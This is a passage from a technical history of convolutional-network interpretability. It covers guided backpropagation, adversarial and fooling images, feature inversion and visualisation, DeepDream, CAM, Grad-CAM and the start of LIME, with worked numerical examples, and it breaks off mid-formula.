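Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, a study of which parts of a convnet are necessary for good results. They removed max pooling and instead shrank the feature maps with convolutional layers whose filters move two positions at a time.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, their best network without pooling had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.74% for the version with pooling. Replacing each pooling step with a convolutional layer also added weights, so they built a control with both the extra convolutions and the pooling, which had an error of 9.31%. Pooling was evidently not essential for small images. For ImageNet, they trained a larger network with twelve convolutional layers and fewer than 10 million parameters. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of the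 validation photographs, close to AlexNet's 40.7%.

A network without pooling has no switches to carry detail from a photograph into a deconvnet picture, so the Freiburg group could send a signal from a unit down to the pixels and obtain a picture that depended on the network alone. This worked for the first three layers, but the pictures from higher layers had no sharp or recognisable structure. The researchers reasoned that a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so no single image can represent it. To get a clear picture, they needed to bring back information from a particular photograph.

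Guided backpropagation takes information about the photograph from the ReLUs. When a photograph goes through the network, some ReLUs receive positive inputs and others negative ones, in a pattern specific to that photograph. The ordinary backward pass uses this pattern, but the deconvnet ignores it. Guided backpropagation uses it and also keeps the deconvnet's condition that the signal from the layer above must be positive.

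### The three rules on one example

For one ReLU, let x be its input on the way up and g the signal that reaches it from above on the way down. The signal it passes on is:

- gradient: g if x > 0, otherwise 0
- deconvnet: g if g > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: g if x > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

The following table applies the rules to three ReLUs, A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
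| Forward input x | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal from above g | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A is active, and its signal of −4 means slightly more activity would lower the class score. The gradient includes this evidence against the class, while the other two methods discard it.

B is inactive, so the true derivative is zero. The deconvnet still passes on the 5, so the picture may include a pattern that B did not detect in this photograph.

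C is active and supports the class, so all three methods pass its signal on unchanged.

If the three ReLUs take input from the same pixel, each with a weight of 1, the pixel receives −4 + 0 + 6 = 2 from the gradient, 11 from the deconvnet and 6 from guided backpropagation. Only the gradient's value, 2, is the rate at which the score changes with the pixel. Springenberg and his co-authors acknowledge this in a caption, writing that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version".

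Discarding negative signals can also remove evidence in favour of a class. Suppose an active unit detects snow and counts against "leopard", with a signal of −3. If raising a certain pixel by 1 lowers the snow unit's activity by 2, it raises the "leopard" score by 6, so the gradient gives the pixel a value of (−3) × (−2) = 6. Guided backpropagation stops the −3 at the snow unit, and the pixel gets nothing by this route. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out in a guided backpropagation picture only if some path connects it to the output through active units, with a positive derivative at every step. The picture therefore shows features whose presence supports the output, and omits pixels that matter because they rule something out.

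### Sharper pictures

To compare the methods fairly, the Freiburg group needed switches for the deconvnet, so they added max pooling to their ImageNet network after training it. Guided backpropagation gave equally clear pictures with and without the switches. The deconvnet failed completely without them, and even with them it did worse than guided backpropagation. Because a network trained without pooling might put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, the group repeated the comparison on a copy of AlexNet trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

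They called the new reconstructions "significantly more accurate", but they had judged them by eye and had no measure of accuracy. Others also judged by eye. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues applied several methods to photographs of an indigo bunting and a saxophone, and saw clear progress because guided backpropagation produced the sharpest images. They then used it to compare four networks on two more photographs. The more accurate networks seemed to have more sharply focused features, which they presented as an example of how such pictures help people understand a network's performance.

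Guided backpropagation was also easy to adopt because it changes only one rule in the backward pass, which every convnet program already contains. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, and traced the network's answers to pixels in the picture and words in the question.

Mahendran and Vedaldi investigated where the sharpness came from. They ran AlexNet backwards from one strongly active unit in eight ways, combining four treatments of the ReLU with two of pooling. The edges of the object appeared only when the method discarded negative signals during the backward pass. Using the ReLU pattern from the photograph made the picture even sharper, while the pooling switches helped only a little.

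The sharper pictures were not consistently better at locating objects. In the segmentation test on AlexNet, a method that uses the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation labeled 82.3% of pixels correctly, against 82.8% for the plain gradient. On a deeper network it was slightly ahead, with 83.3% against 82.5%. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that GrabCut works better with a diffuse map, because a map concentrated on edges can leave holes in the object. Still, sharpness is a poor guide to how informative a map is, and guided backpropagation later did badly in tests that replaced a network's trained weights with random ones.

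Another experiment in the same paper raised doubts about all three methods. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the resulting switches and ReLU pattern. They then started the backward calculation from the most active unit in a layer, from a randomly chosen unit, and from a random mixture of all the units. The resulting pictures barely differed in the deeper layers, including the class scores, although they should have changed considerably if they described the chosen unit.

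The gradient and guided backpropagation tend to highlight the main object in a photograph, but mostly because the forward pass has already determined which ReLUs and pooling positions let a signal through. Choosing a different class changes the signal sent back from the top of the network but not these gates. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to explain one class score, although Mahendran and Vedaldi demonstrated it with example pictures and did not measure how similar the maps for different classes were. They argued that activation maximisation avoids the problem because it starts from noise instead of a chosen photograph, and the gates change as the image changes.

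## Images synthesised from networks, 2013 to 2017

A synthesised image is not based on a particular photograph, so it can show what a network has learned in general but not why it gave one picture a particular label. Erhan's group had introduced activation maximisation in 2009, and Simonyan's group applied it to ImageNet classes in 2013, in the same paper as their saliency maps. Over the next four years this work grew into a separate branch of research called feature visualisation. The main difficulty was that an image could strongly excite a unit or a class and still be unrecognisable to people, so researchers added assumptions about what natural images look like. This made the pictures clearer, but it also made it harder to tell which features came from the network and which from the assumptions.

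### Random directions and adversarial images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported two results that made such pictures harder to interpret. The co-authors included Sutskever, Erhan and also Fergus, who had published the deconvnet paper with Zeiler a month earlier.

Zeiler and Fergus had examined feature maps one at a time, as if each represented something meaningful. Szegedy's group tested this assumption by looking at combinations of units, called directions. A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer, and an image's score in that direction is the weighted sum of its activations. Suppose a layer has two units, and three images produce the activations (5, 0), (0, 5) and (4, 4). The first image activates the first unit most. In the direction (0.6, 0.8), the images score 3, 4 and 5.6, so the third ranks highest.

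The group chose random directions and found the images that scored highest along each one, among handwritten digits and ImageNet's validation photographs. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. One direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The group inferred that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the meaning in the upper layers. However, they judged the resemblance by eye, from a few rows of images. *Feature Visualization* later reported that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than single units do, and cited a study by Bau, Zhou and colleagues with a similar result.

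The other result concerned photographs that a network already classified correctly. For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖, provided that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1

They found approximate solutions by following the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, a quantity closely related to what a saliency map displays. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. On AlexNet, the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The altered photographs in the paper looked the same as the originals, and AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich".

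Random noise is far less effective than adversarial changes. In tests on handwritten digits, all with non-convolutional networks, adversarial changes averaging about 0.065 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Noise about 15 times as large left 51% of the digits correctly classified, even though people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes also fooled networks they were not designed for, though much less reliably. The group trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data, and one misread 5.9% of the images altered to fool the other. When the group enlarged the changes to 0.1, it misread 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

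Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because of their linear nature. Suppose a linear score is computed from AlexNet's 150,528 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Someone then changes every input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add 15. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04.

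If this explanation is right, the evidence for "ostrich" can be spread so thinly over the whole image that a person would not see it in an attribution map. Activation maximisation, which follows the same kind of gradient, could then also raise a class score without producing an image of the object.

### Rebuilding a photograph from one layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, studied a whole layer at once. They recorded a layer's output for a photograph, then started from random noise and searched for an image that would give the same output. This is called inversion:

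x* = the image x that minimises ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Φ(x) is the layer's output for image x, Φ₀ is the recorded output, R is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Inversion uses only the layer's output, without the switches that the deconvnet needs from the photograph, so whatever reappears in the picture must come from that output or from the penalty.

One part of the penalty keeps pixel values within a normal range. The other, total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of pixels with the values 0, 2, 0, 2, the total is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, compared with 4 for 0, 0, 2, 2 and about 1.3 for a ramp from 0 to 2 in three equal steps. Penalising total variation therefore suppresses speckle but also blurs sharp edges.

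Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 validation photographs.

| Source of the features | What the reconstructions looked like |
|---|---|
| First few layers | Practically the original photograph |
| Later convolutional layers | Still faithful to the photograph, but increasingly fuzzy |
| Hidden fully connected layers (4,096 numbers each) | Similar parts in a different arrangement |
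| Class scores (1,000 numbers) | Some recognisable parts, often repeated at different positions and sizes |

An abstract pattern that belonged to no ImageNet class also left visible traces in every layer. Another test reconstructed images from each of the two groups of filters that Krizhevsky had placed on separate graphics cards. Reconstructions from one group kept mainly broad areas of colour, and those from the other kept fine detail in light and dark, although nobody had designed the groups to differ in this way.

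They measured the error by dividing the difference between the two outputs by the average difference between the outputs for two different photographs. Their inversion of HOG features had an error of 28%, compared with 66% for HOGgles, but it took a minute per image, while HOGgles took two or three seconds. The error for AlexNet's class scores was 8.5%. A low error means that the features match, but the pictures may still differ. Many images produce nearly the same 1,000 class scores, which makes the scores easy to match.

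The penalty also affects the comparison between layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose its settings partly by how the results looked, and made it 100 times stronger for the last layers than for the first, so some of the growing fuzziness may come from the penalty. With the weakest setting, the error for the class scores fell to 5.3%. They noted that a much weaker penalty still gave accurate inversions, but these hardly resembled natural images.

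Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's activations. It recovered colours and rough outlines even from the class probabilities. A network trained on photographs can also learn which colours are likely, so a plausible reconstruction does not prove that the activations preserved every detail.

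Inversion differs in purpose from attribution because a layer may keep information that the classifier never uses. For example, the colour of a car can be recovered from the class scores even though it doesn't make "car" any more likely.

### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images for a copy of AlexNet. The algorithm kept the best image for each of the 1,000 classes. At each step it picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran it through the network. If the network assigned the new image a higher probability for any class than that class's current best, the new image replaced the old one.

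The researchers tried two ways of describing an image. In the direct version, every pixel could change independently, and the results looked like television static. After 20,000 generations the network's median confidence was 21.59%, although for 45 classes it assigned one of these images to the class with at least 99% confidence. In the indirect version, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, a method that tends to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88.11%, about as high as for natural images. Gradient ascent, the procedure Simonyan's group had used, also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

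Nguyen and his co-authors had hoped for recognisable pictures, since people had already used the indirect version to breed images that looked like real objects. Some results made sense once a person knew the label. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that the network relied more on small and medium-sized features than on the overall structure of an object.

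Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only to separate its classes. It divides the space of all possible images among them, and most of that space contains nothing like a photograph. An image can therefore lie deep inside the region for "starfish" and far from any photograph of one. A model that also estimated how likely an image is to occur could discount such images, but in 2014 no such model worked well on images as large as ImageNet's.

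They also tried to prevent the problem by retraining:

- **Photographs.** They added 9,000 fooling images to the training set as a 1,001st class. The median confidence of newly evolved images then fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the extra class, so it had learned to detect the style of the images.
- **Digits.** Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help. Evolution still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

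Switching to a different network gave only partial protection. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a more accurate network with a different design. With 1,000 classes, chance would produce far less agreement.

Fooling images were a more direct problem for feature visualisation than adversarial images, which are real photographs with changes too small to notice. Fooling images showed that an image can score highly for a class without representing it accurately.

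### Faces without a face class

The same three researchers then helped to make synthesised images easier to recognise. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, alternated between a step that raises a unit's activation and a step that makes the image more natural:

x ← r(x + η × ∂a/∂x)

Here a is the activation, η is the step size, and r is a small correction to the image. They combined four corrections:

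- shrinking all pixel values slightly, so that a few extreme ones do not dominate;
- blurring the image, which removes fine speckle;
- setting the faintest pixels to zero;
- setting to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation, estimated as the pixel's value times its derivative.

The last of these is a simple attribution method inside a feature-visualisation program. Yosinski's group tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four. The combination they liked best left out the attribution method and used only shrinking and blurring.

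The pictures of gorillas, beetles and other classes were much clearer than earlier ones. The group wrote that a viewer could nearly always guess the class from a set of them, but did not test this on people. They took the long-range structure in the images, such as a beetle's whole body, as a sign that classifiers learn more about objects than the fooling images had suggested. In their view, earlier researchers had used assumptions that were too weak.

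They also suggested why an unconstrained search produces so much fine detail. In AlexNet's first layer, the filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the finest. The next layer may need larger weights on the fine filters, which would amplify fine detail in the gradient because the backward pass multiplies by the same weights. Pooling, and filters that move several pixels at a time, leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which *Feature Visualization* identifies as another likely cause.

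The group's other contribution was a free program that displays a network's activations live as someone moves in front of a webcam. In the fifth convolutional layer of a near-copy of AlexNet, feature map 151 responded to faces, and continued to respond when they moved, turned or changed size. ImageNet has no class for faces, but many of its photographs contain people, and a face is presumably useful evidence for other classes.

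The nine training images that most excited this map all showed human faces, but in use it also responded to a cat and to lions. Another map, whose top nine images suggested that it detected dogs' faces, also responded to flowers on a blanket. Zeiler and Fergus had relied on the top nine images, so their descriptions of feature maps may also have been too narrow. The face map seems to conflict with Szegedy's claim about single units, but both findings can be true, because some units may have a clear meaning even if many mixtures of units do too.

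### Inceptionism

On 18 June 2015 three Google engineers published the blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). It first showed images of classes made from noise, with the constraint that neighbouring pixels should be similar. The images for "dumbbell" all included parts of a muscular arm. The engineers suggested that the network might never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm.

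This is a useful discovery about a class, and the error rate would not have shown it. But it does not show whether the arm mattered in a particular photograph. To find out, someone would have to cover the arm and run the network again, as Zeiler and Fergus had done with a dog's face.

For the best-known pictures, the engineers began with an ordinary photograph and chose a layer instead of a class. The program then changed the photograph to strengthen whatever the layer already responded to. *Feature Visualization* describes this as maximising the sum of the layer's squared activations. The derivative of a² is 2a, so an activation of 3 is pushed up three times as strongly as an activation of 1, and the strongest patterns grow fastest. After many steps, a cloud that slightly resembled a bird became a detailed bird, and horizons filled with towers and pagodas. Animals appeared everywhere because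 the network's training images were mostly of animals.

Google later called the method DeepDream. Digital Trends introduced it to readers of technology news in *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing*, and a couple of weeks after the post, Motionographer recommended it to animators in *Journey through the layers of the mind*. The pictures also attracted researchers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) recalled that DeepDream caused "a great deal of excitement" about what networks contain.

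A DeepDream picture starts from a photograph, as a saliency map does, but it shows what a layer can respond to and is not an attribution. If a bird appears in a cloud, the network may still have labelled the original photograph on quite different evidence.

### From pictures of units to circuits

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his colleagues at Google ordered the earlier methods by how strongly they constrain the image. An unconstrained search finds adversarial patterns. The most constrained search can only pick real photographs, which may contain things that merely accompany what the unit detects. In 2016 Nguyen and his co-authors had used a strong constraint, searching only among images that a separate generator network could produce. Their images were the most realistic so far, but it was unclear how much of each one came from the generator.

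The article also describes generating several images per unit, with a reward for differences between them. These images showed that one unit, which had appeared to detect the tops of dogs' heads, responded mainly to fur. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious feature in common.

Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) acknowledged that synthesised images don't show how a unit affects what the network does. *Zoom In* tried to show this by following the weights from unit to unit. The researchers, then at OpenAI, called a small group of connected features a circuit. Their best example was a family of units that respond to curves at different angles. Synthesised images for these units contained curves, as did the photographs that activated them. When the researchers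 rotated a photograph, one unit's response fell and the response of the unit for the next angle rose. They could also read a method for detecting curves from the weights, and when they set the weights by hand to follow that method, the new units behaved much like the originals.

This is much stronger evidence than a picture alone, but it took detailed work on one simple feature. Units that respond to several unrelated things are harder to trace. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them may stand for 25 relationships. Olah and his co-authors therefore defined features as directions, which need not be single units, much as Szegedy's group had proposed in 2013.

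Researchers still dispute whether the pictures help people understand units. In a common test, participants study images that represent a unit and then choose which of two new images excites it more. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) argues that people can pass without understanding the unit. For example, if the images that excite it least all show corn, a participant can rule out the new image with corn. The paper describes a control that replaces the informative images with uninformative ones, so anyone who scores above 50% must be using a shortcut.

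*VITAL* (2025) also asked its 58 participants some questions without such aids, including one that asked them to describe a synthesised image in a few words. It reports that its images had a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher than those from rival methods. This compares synthesised images only with each other, so it does not show whether they are more useful than photographs. People can disagree about photographs too. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), most of the quoted participants described one unit as responding to branches, but one thought it might respond to the habitat or size of the bird sitting on them.

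Some researchers now use the same technique to study the brain. They train a model to predict brain activity from images, then synthesise an image that maximises the predicted activity in one area. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) also showed some of the images to people in a brain scanner, which tests the images against measured brain activity as well as the model's predictions.

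In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), the synthesised image for a brain area that responds to faces contained a skin-coloured blob in the centre. The area's predicted response to this image was 9.6 standard deviations above the average for natural images, while the best natural image reached about 2.5. The paper therefore calls its synthesised images extrapolations, since nobody had measured how a brain responds to anything so extreme.

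## Class activation maps, Grad-CAM and LIME, 2014 to 2016

Zeiler and Fergus made their pictures for researchers trying to understand and improve a network. By 2016 other researchers were showing explanations to students and paid online workers to test whether the explanations helped them decide which classifier to trust. Two of the three new methods, the class activation map (CAM) and Grad-CAM, combine a network's late feature maps into a coarse map of the evidence for a class. The third, LIME, works on any classifier because it needs only the classifier's output. The work that led to CAM began with a network that had not been trained to recognise objects.

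### Object detectors in a scene network

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network with AlexNet's design that sorted photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Its 2.4 million training photographs had labels for scenes but not for objects such as beds or lamps.

The MIT group first tested how little of a photograph the network needed to recognise the scene. Their software removed one segment at a time, always the one whose loss least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. They ran this on photographs in which people had outlined every object. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, compared with 28% for walls and 21% for windows. Paintings remained in 81% of art galleries.

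They then looked for the part of a photograph that activated a single unit by covering small patches in turn, using about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph. Units in the last pooling layer responded to regions about 72 pixels wide on average, although the network's architecture allowed up to 195.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 60 image regions that activated each unit most. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme as a colour, a texture, an object and so on. Each set included three deliberately wrong images to catch careless workers. Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 15 detected buildings, 9 people and 6 lamps, while 115 did not detect objects. This was a considerable improvement on the method of Zeiler and Fergus, who had described their feature maps themselves, from nine images per map.

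Across object classes, the number of detectors had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the object was the most useful one for identifying a scene, but only 0.54 with how often it appeared in a set of scene photographs. Training had apparently produced detectors for objects that helped identify scenes.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the workers' labelling with a program that compares the regions where a unit is active with outlines of labelled objects, parts and textures. They also tested the claim by Szegedy's group that random mixtures of units are as meaningful as single units. When they replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene network with random mixtures that preserved all the information, the mixtures detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

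Late feature maps often show where an object is. In AlexNet, however, the fully connected layers combine all positions before the network computes a class score, so the maps alone do not show which positions the score depended on.

### Deriving the class activation map

*Network In Network* (2013) had proposed replacing the fully connected layers at the end of a convnet with global average pooling, which averages each feature map in the last convolutional layer and passes the averages to the softmax. This was meant to prevent overfitting, since averaging has no weights to train, unlike fully connected layers, which have many.

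Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, realised that this ending also makes the class score easy to trace back to positions in the image. They put one layer of class weights after the averages, so the score for class c is

S(c) = Σ w(k, c) × average of Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map, w(k, c) is its weight for the class, and the sum runs over all the maps. The class activation map uses the same weights but leaves out the averaging:

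M(i, j) = Σ w(k, c) × Aₖ(i, j)

Suppose a network has two feature maps, one for fur and one for wheels. The class "dog" has weights of 2 and −1, and the class "car" has weights of −1 and 3.

```
fur        wheels     CAM for "dog"    CAM for "car"

8  0       0  4       16  -4           -8  12
4  0       0  4        8  -4           -4  12

mean 3     mean 2     mean 4           mean 3
```

The "dog" score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4, which is also the mean of the "dog" map. The "car" score is −1 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 3, again the mean of its map. They always match, apart from any bias, because averaging the maps and then weighting them gives the same result as doing it in the other order. (Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and wrote the pooling step as a sum, in which case the map's total equals the score.)

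CAM divides the score exactly among the positions. In the example, the top left cell contributes 16 / 4 = 4 points to "dog", the bottom left cell contributes 2, and each cell on the right subtracts 1. The maps also change with the class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. By contrast, the gradient, deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures that Mahendran and Vedaldi examined barely changed with the choice of unit.

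The division is exact only at the last feature maps. The software enlarges the map to fit over the photograph, treating each cell as if it described only the pixels directly beneath it. Each cell in a 14-by-14 map covers a 16-by-16-pixel square of a 224-by-224-pixel image, but units in late layers may respond to a much larger area, such as the 72-pixel regions in the scene network. Evidence can therefore lie some way outside the bright part of the map.

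### What the change of architecture cost

Neither AlexNet nor VGGnet, a deeper network from Oxford, ends in global average pooling. To apply CAM to them, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters and the pooling step, then trained the modified networks further on the ILSVRC photographs. GoogLeNet already ended in global average pooling, but its last maps were only seven by seven, so they removed some of its convolutional layers to get maps of 14 by 14.

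The top-5 classification error rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGGnet and from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet. AlexNet's error rose more, from 19.5% to 26.3%, though adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 20.9%. A more basic problem is that the map explains the modified network, which has different weights, so it can't show why the original VGGnet gave a particular answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested the maps on the ILSVRC localisation task without training on any bounding boxes. They kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The modified GoogLeNet had a top-5 localisation error of 42.9% on the test set, compared with 46.4% for the 2013 saliency maps from Simonyan's group.

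The paper's abstract instead gives a lower error of 37.1%, described there as remarkably close to the 34.2% of AlexNet trained with boxes. The 37.1% figure comes from a different use of the five guesses: two boxes, one tight and one loose, for each of the top two classes, and one loose box for the third. The group adopted this rule because it improved results on the validation set, which they could know only by comparing their boxes with the true ones. GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7%, so a large gap remained between networks of similar design trained with and without boxes.

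Others in the field also used true boxes to choose their settings. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) compared CAM with five newer methods, using the same data and the same rules for choosing settings. They found no major improvement over CAM. In the longer *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), only one of the newer methods had a higher average than CAM on ImageNet, by 0.2 percentage points.

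Many of these methods were attempts to fix a known fault. *CAM Back Again* (2024) explains that the maps tend to highlight small, distinctive parts of an object, such as the heads of hens and of briards, a breed of sheepdog. A bounding box based on such a map fits the object badly, but the map may still show accurately what the network used, if it recognises hens by their heads.

An experiment with 200 species of bird gives better evidence that the maps find useful regions. A classifier built on the modified GoogLeNet identified 63.0% of the birds from whole photographs. When the researchers cropped the photographs to the boxes from the maps and retrained the classifier, it identified 67.8%. With boxes drawn by people instead, it identified 70.5%.

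### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to make similar maps without changing or retraining the network. An ordinary network has no single weight connecting a late feature map to a class, so they estimated one from gradients. They computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of the feature map, then took the average:

α(k, c) = average over all positions of ∂S(c) / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

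map = ReLU( Σ α(k, c) × Aₖ )

The toy network shows the connection with CAM. Each map has four cells, so raising one cell of the fur map by 1 raises the map's average by 0.25 and the "dog" score by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. This is the same for every cell, so α is 0.5 for fur and, by the same calculation, −0.25 for wheels. The weighted sum is the CAM divided by four, and the ReLU removes its negative values:

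```
weighted sum     after ReLU

4  -1            4  0
2  -1            2  0
```

In a network with fully connected layers, the derivative can differ from cell to cell. If the four derivatives for a feature map are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the score depends on where that feature appears, but the average is zero, so the feature map has no effect on the heatmap. The heatmap's values also no longer have to add up to the score. Bau points out that the averaging has no simple theoretical justification, only evidence that it works well in practice.

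The ReLU removes regions that count against the class, which often belong to other objects. In tests of drawing boxes around objects, using a single crop of each photograph, omitting the ReLU raised the top-1 (one-guess) localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0%.

The table compares three methods on ILSVRC validation photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues used the same version of VGGnet for Grad-CAM and the gradient maps, and took the CAM figures from the modified network. The last column is an estimate from the two top-5 errors.

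| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-5 classification error | Good box, given the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps with GrabCut | 61.1% | 51.5% | 10.9% | 54% |
| CAM | 57.2% | 45.1% | 12.2% | 62% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 10.9% | 60% |

Grad-CAM located objects slightly better than CAM with one guess at the class and slightly worse with five. Its advantage with one guess came from using the unmodified network, which classified more photographs correctly than CAM's modified one. When the class was right, CAM drew good boxes a little more often. But Grad-CAM worked nearly as well, and people could use it on networks they already had.

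Grad-CAM needs only a differentiable output, so it also works on networks that do more than classify. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to networks that caption pictures and answer questions about them. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part and the map for "yellow" the yellow cap. Grad-CAM is still a standard point of comparison. *Region-CAM* (2025), for example, compares its localisation results with Grad-CAM's.

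Grad-CAM maps are too coarse to show detail, and they missed thin objects such as bicycles. The group therefore enlarged each map and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation picture. The result, called Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes of a tiger cat without the dog beside it. The coarse map selects the region, but the stripes come from guided backpropagation, so doubts about that method's faithfulness also apply to the detail. In later tests in which researchers scrambled a network's weights, Grad-CAM by itself did much better than guided backpropagation.

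### Showing the maps to people

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with Mechanical Turk workers. The first tested whether people could tell which class a visualization was meant to explain. The researchers chose photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, made a visualization for each kind, and asked 43 workers which of the two each visualization showed. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with the deconvnet and 44.44% with guided backpropagation.

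If workers could choose only between the two objects, guessing would be right 50% of the time. In that case, guided backpropagation did not help them, although its pictures look better than the deconvnet's, and Guided Grad-CAM helped modestly. The test measures how well a picture identifies a class. A faithful map may fail to do this if the network relied on something both objects share.

The second study, on trust, compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGGnet, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. For each photograph, 54 workers saw one visualization from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGGnet. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

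The workers identified the better network, but they had already done so with guided backpropagation, which performed badly in the first study. They may have been responding to how clean the pictures looked rather than to the evidence in them. To tell which, a study would need some pairs in which the less accurate network produced the cleaner picture.

To test faithfulness, the researchers compared each method's maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order the regions identically, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than the older methods, but its correlation was still weak.

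In another experiment, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner" and almost zero to both animals. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted them correctly, which the paper describes as robustness. But a map scaled to its own brightest point shows where the evidence for a class lies, not how much there is, so it can look convincing even when the network gives that class almost no probability.

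The most practical example was a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses, trained on 250 images of each from a search engine. It was only 82% accurate on a separate, more balanced test. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which gave the researchers a reason to count the men and women in the training images, though they could have done so without the maps. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set without enlarging it, accuracy rose to 90%.

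### How LIME explains an image

The trust study followed the example of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which had appeared eight months before Grad-CAM. They wanted to explain any classifier to its users, such as a doctor deciding whether to accept a computer's diagnosis. They argued that high accuracy on test data was not enough, because a classifier may depend on something that will be missing in real use.

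Their method is called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It replaces the classifier with a simple model that imitates it for slightly altered versions of one input. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. A separate program divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. LIME makes many copies of the photograph, turning a random selection of superpixels grey in each.
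3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the chosen class.
4. It fits a weighted sum that predicts this probability from which superpixels are visible, using no more than a fixed number of them. The published examples used ten.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

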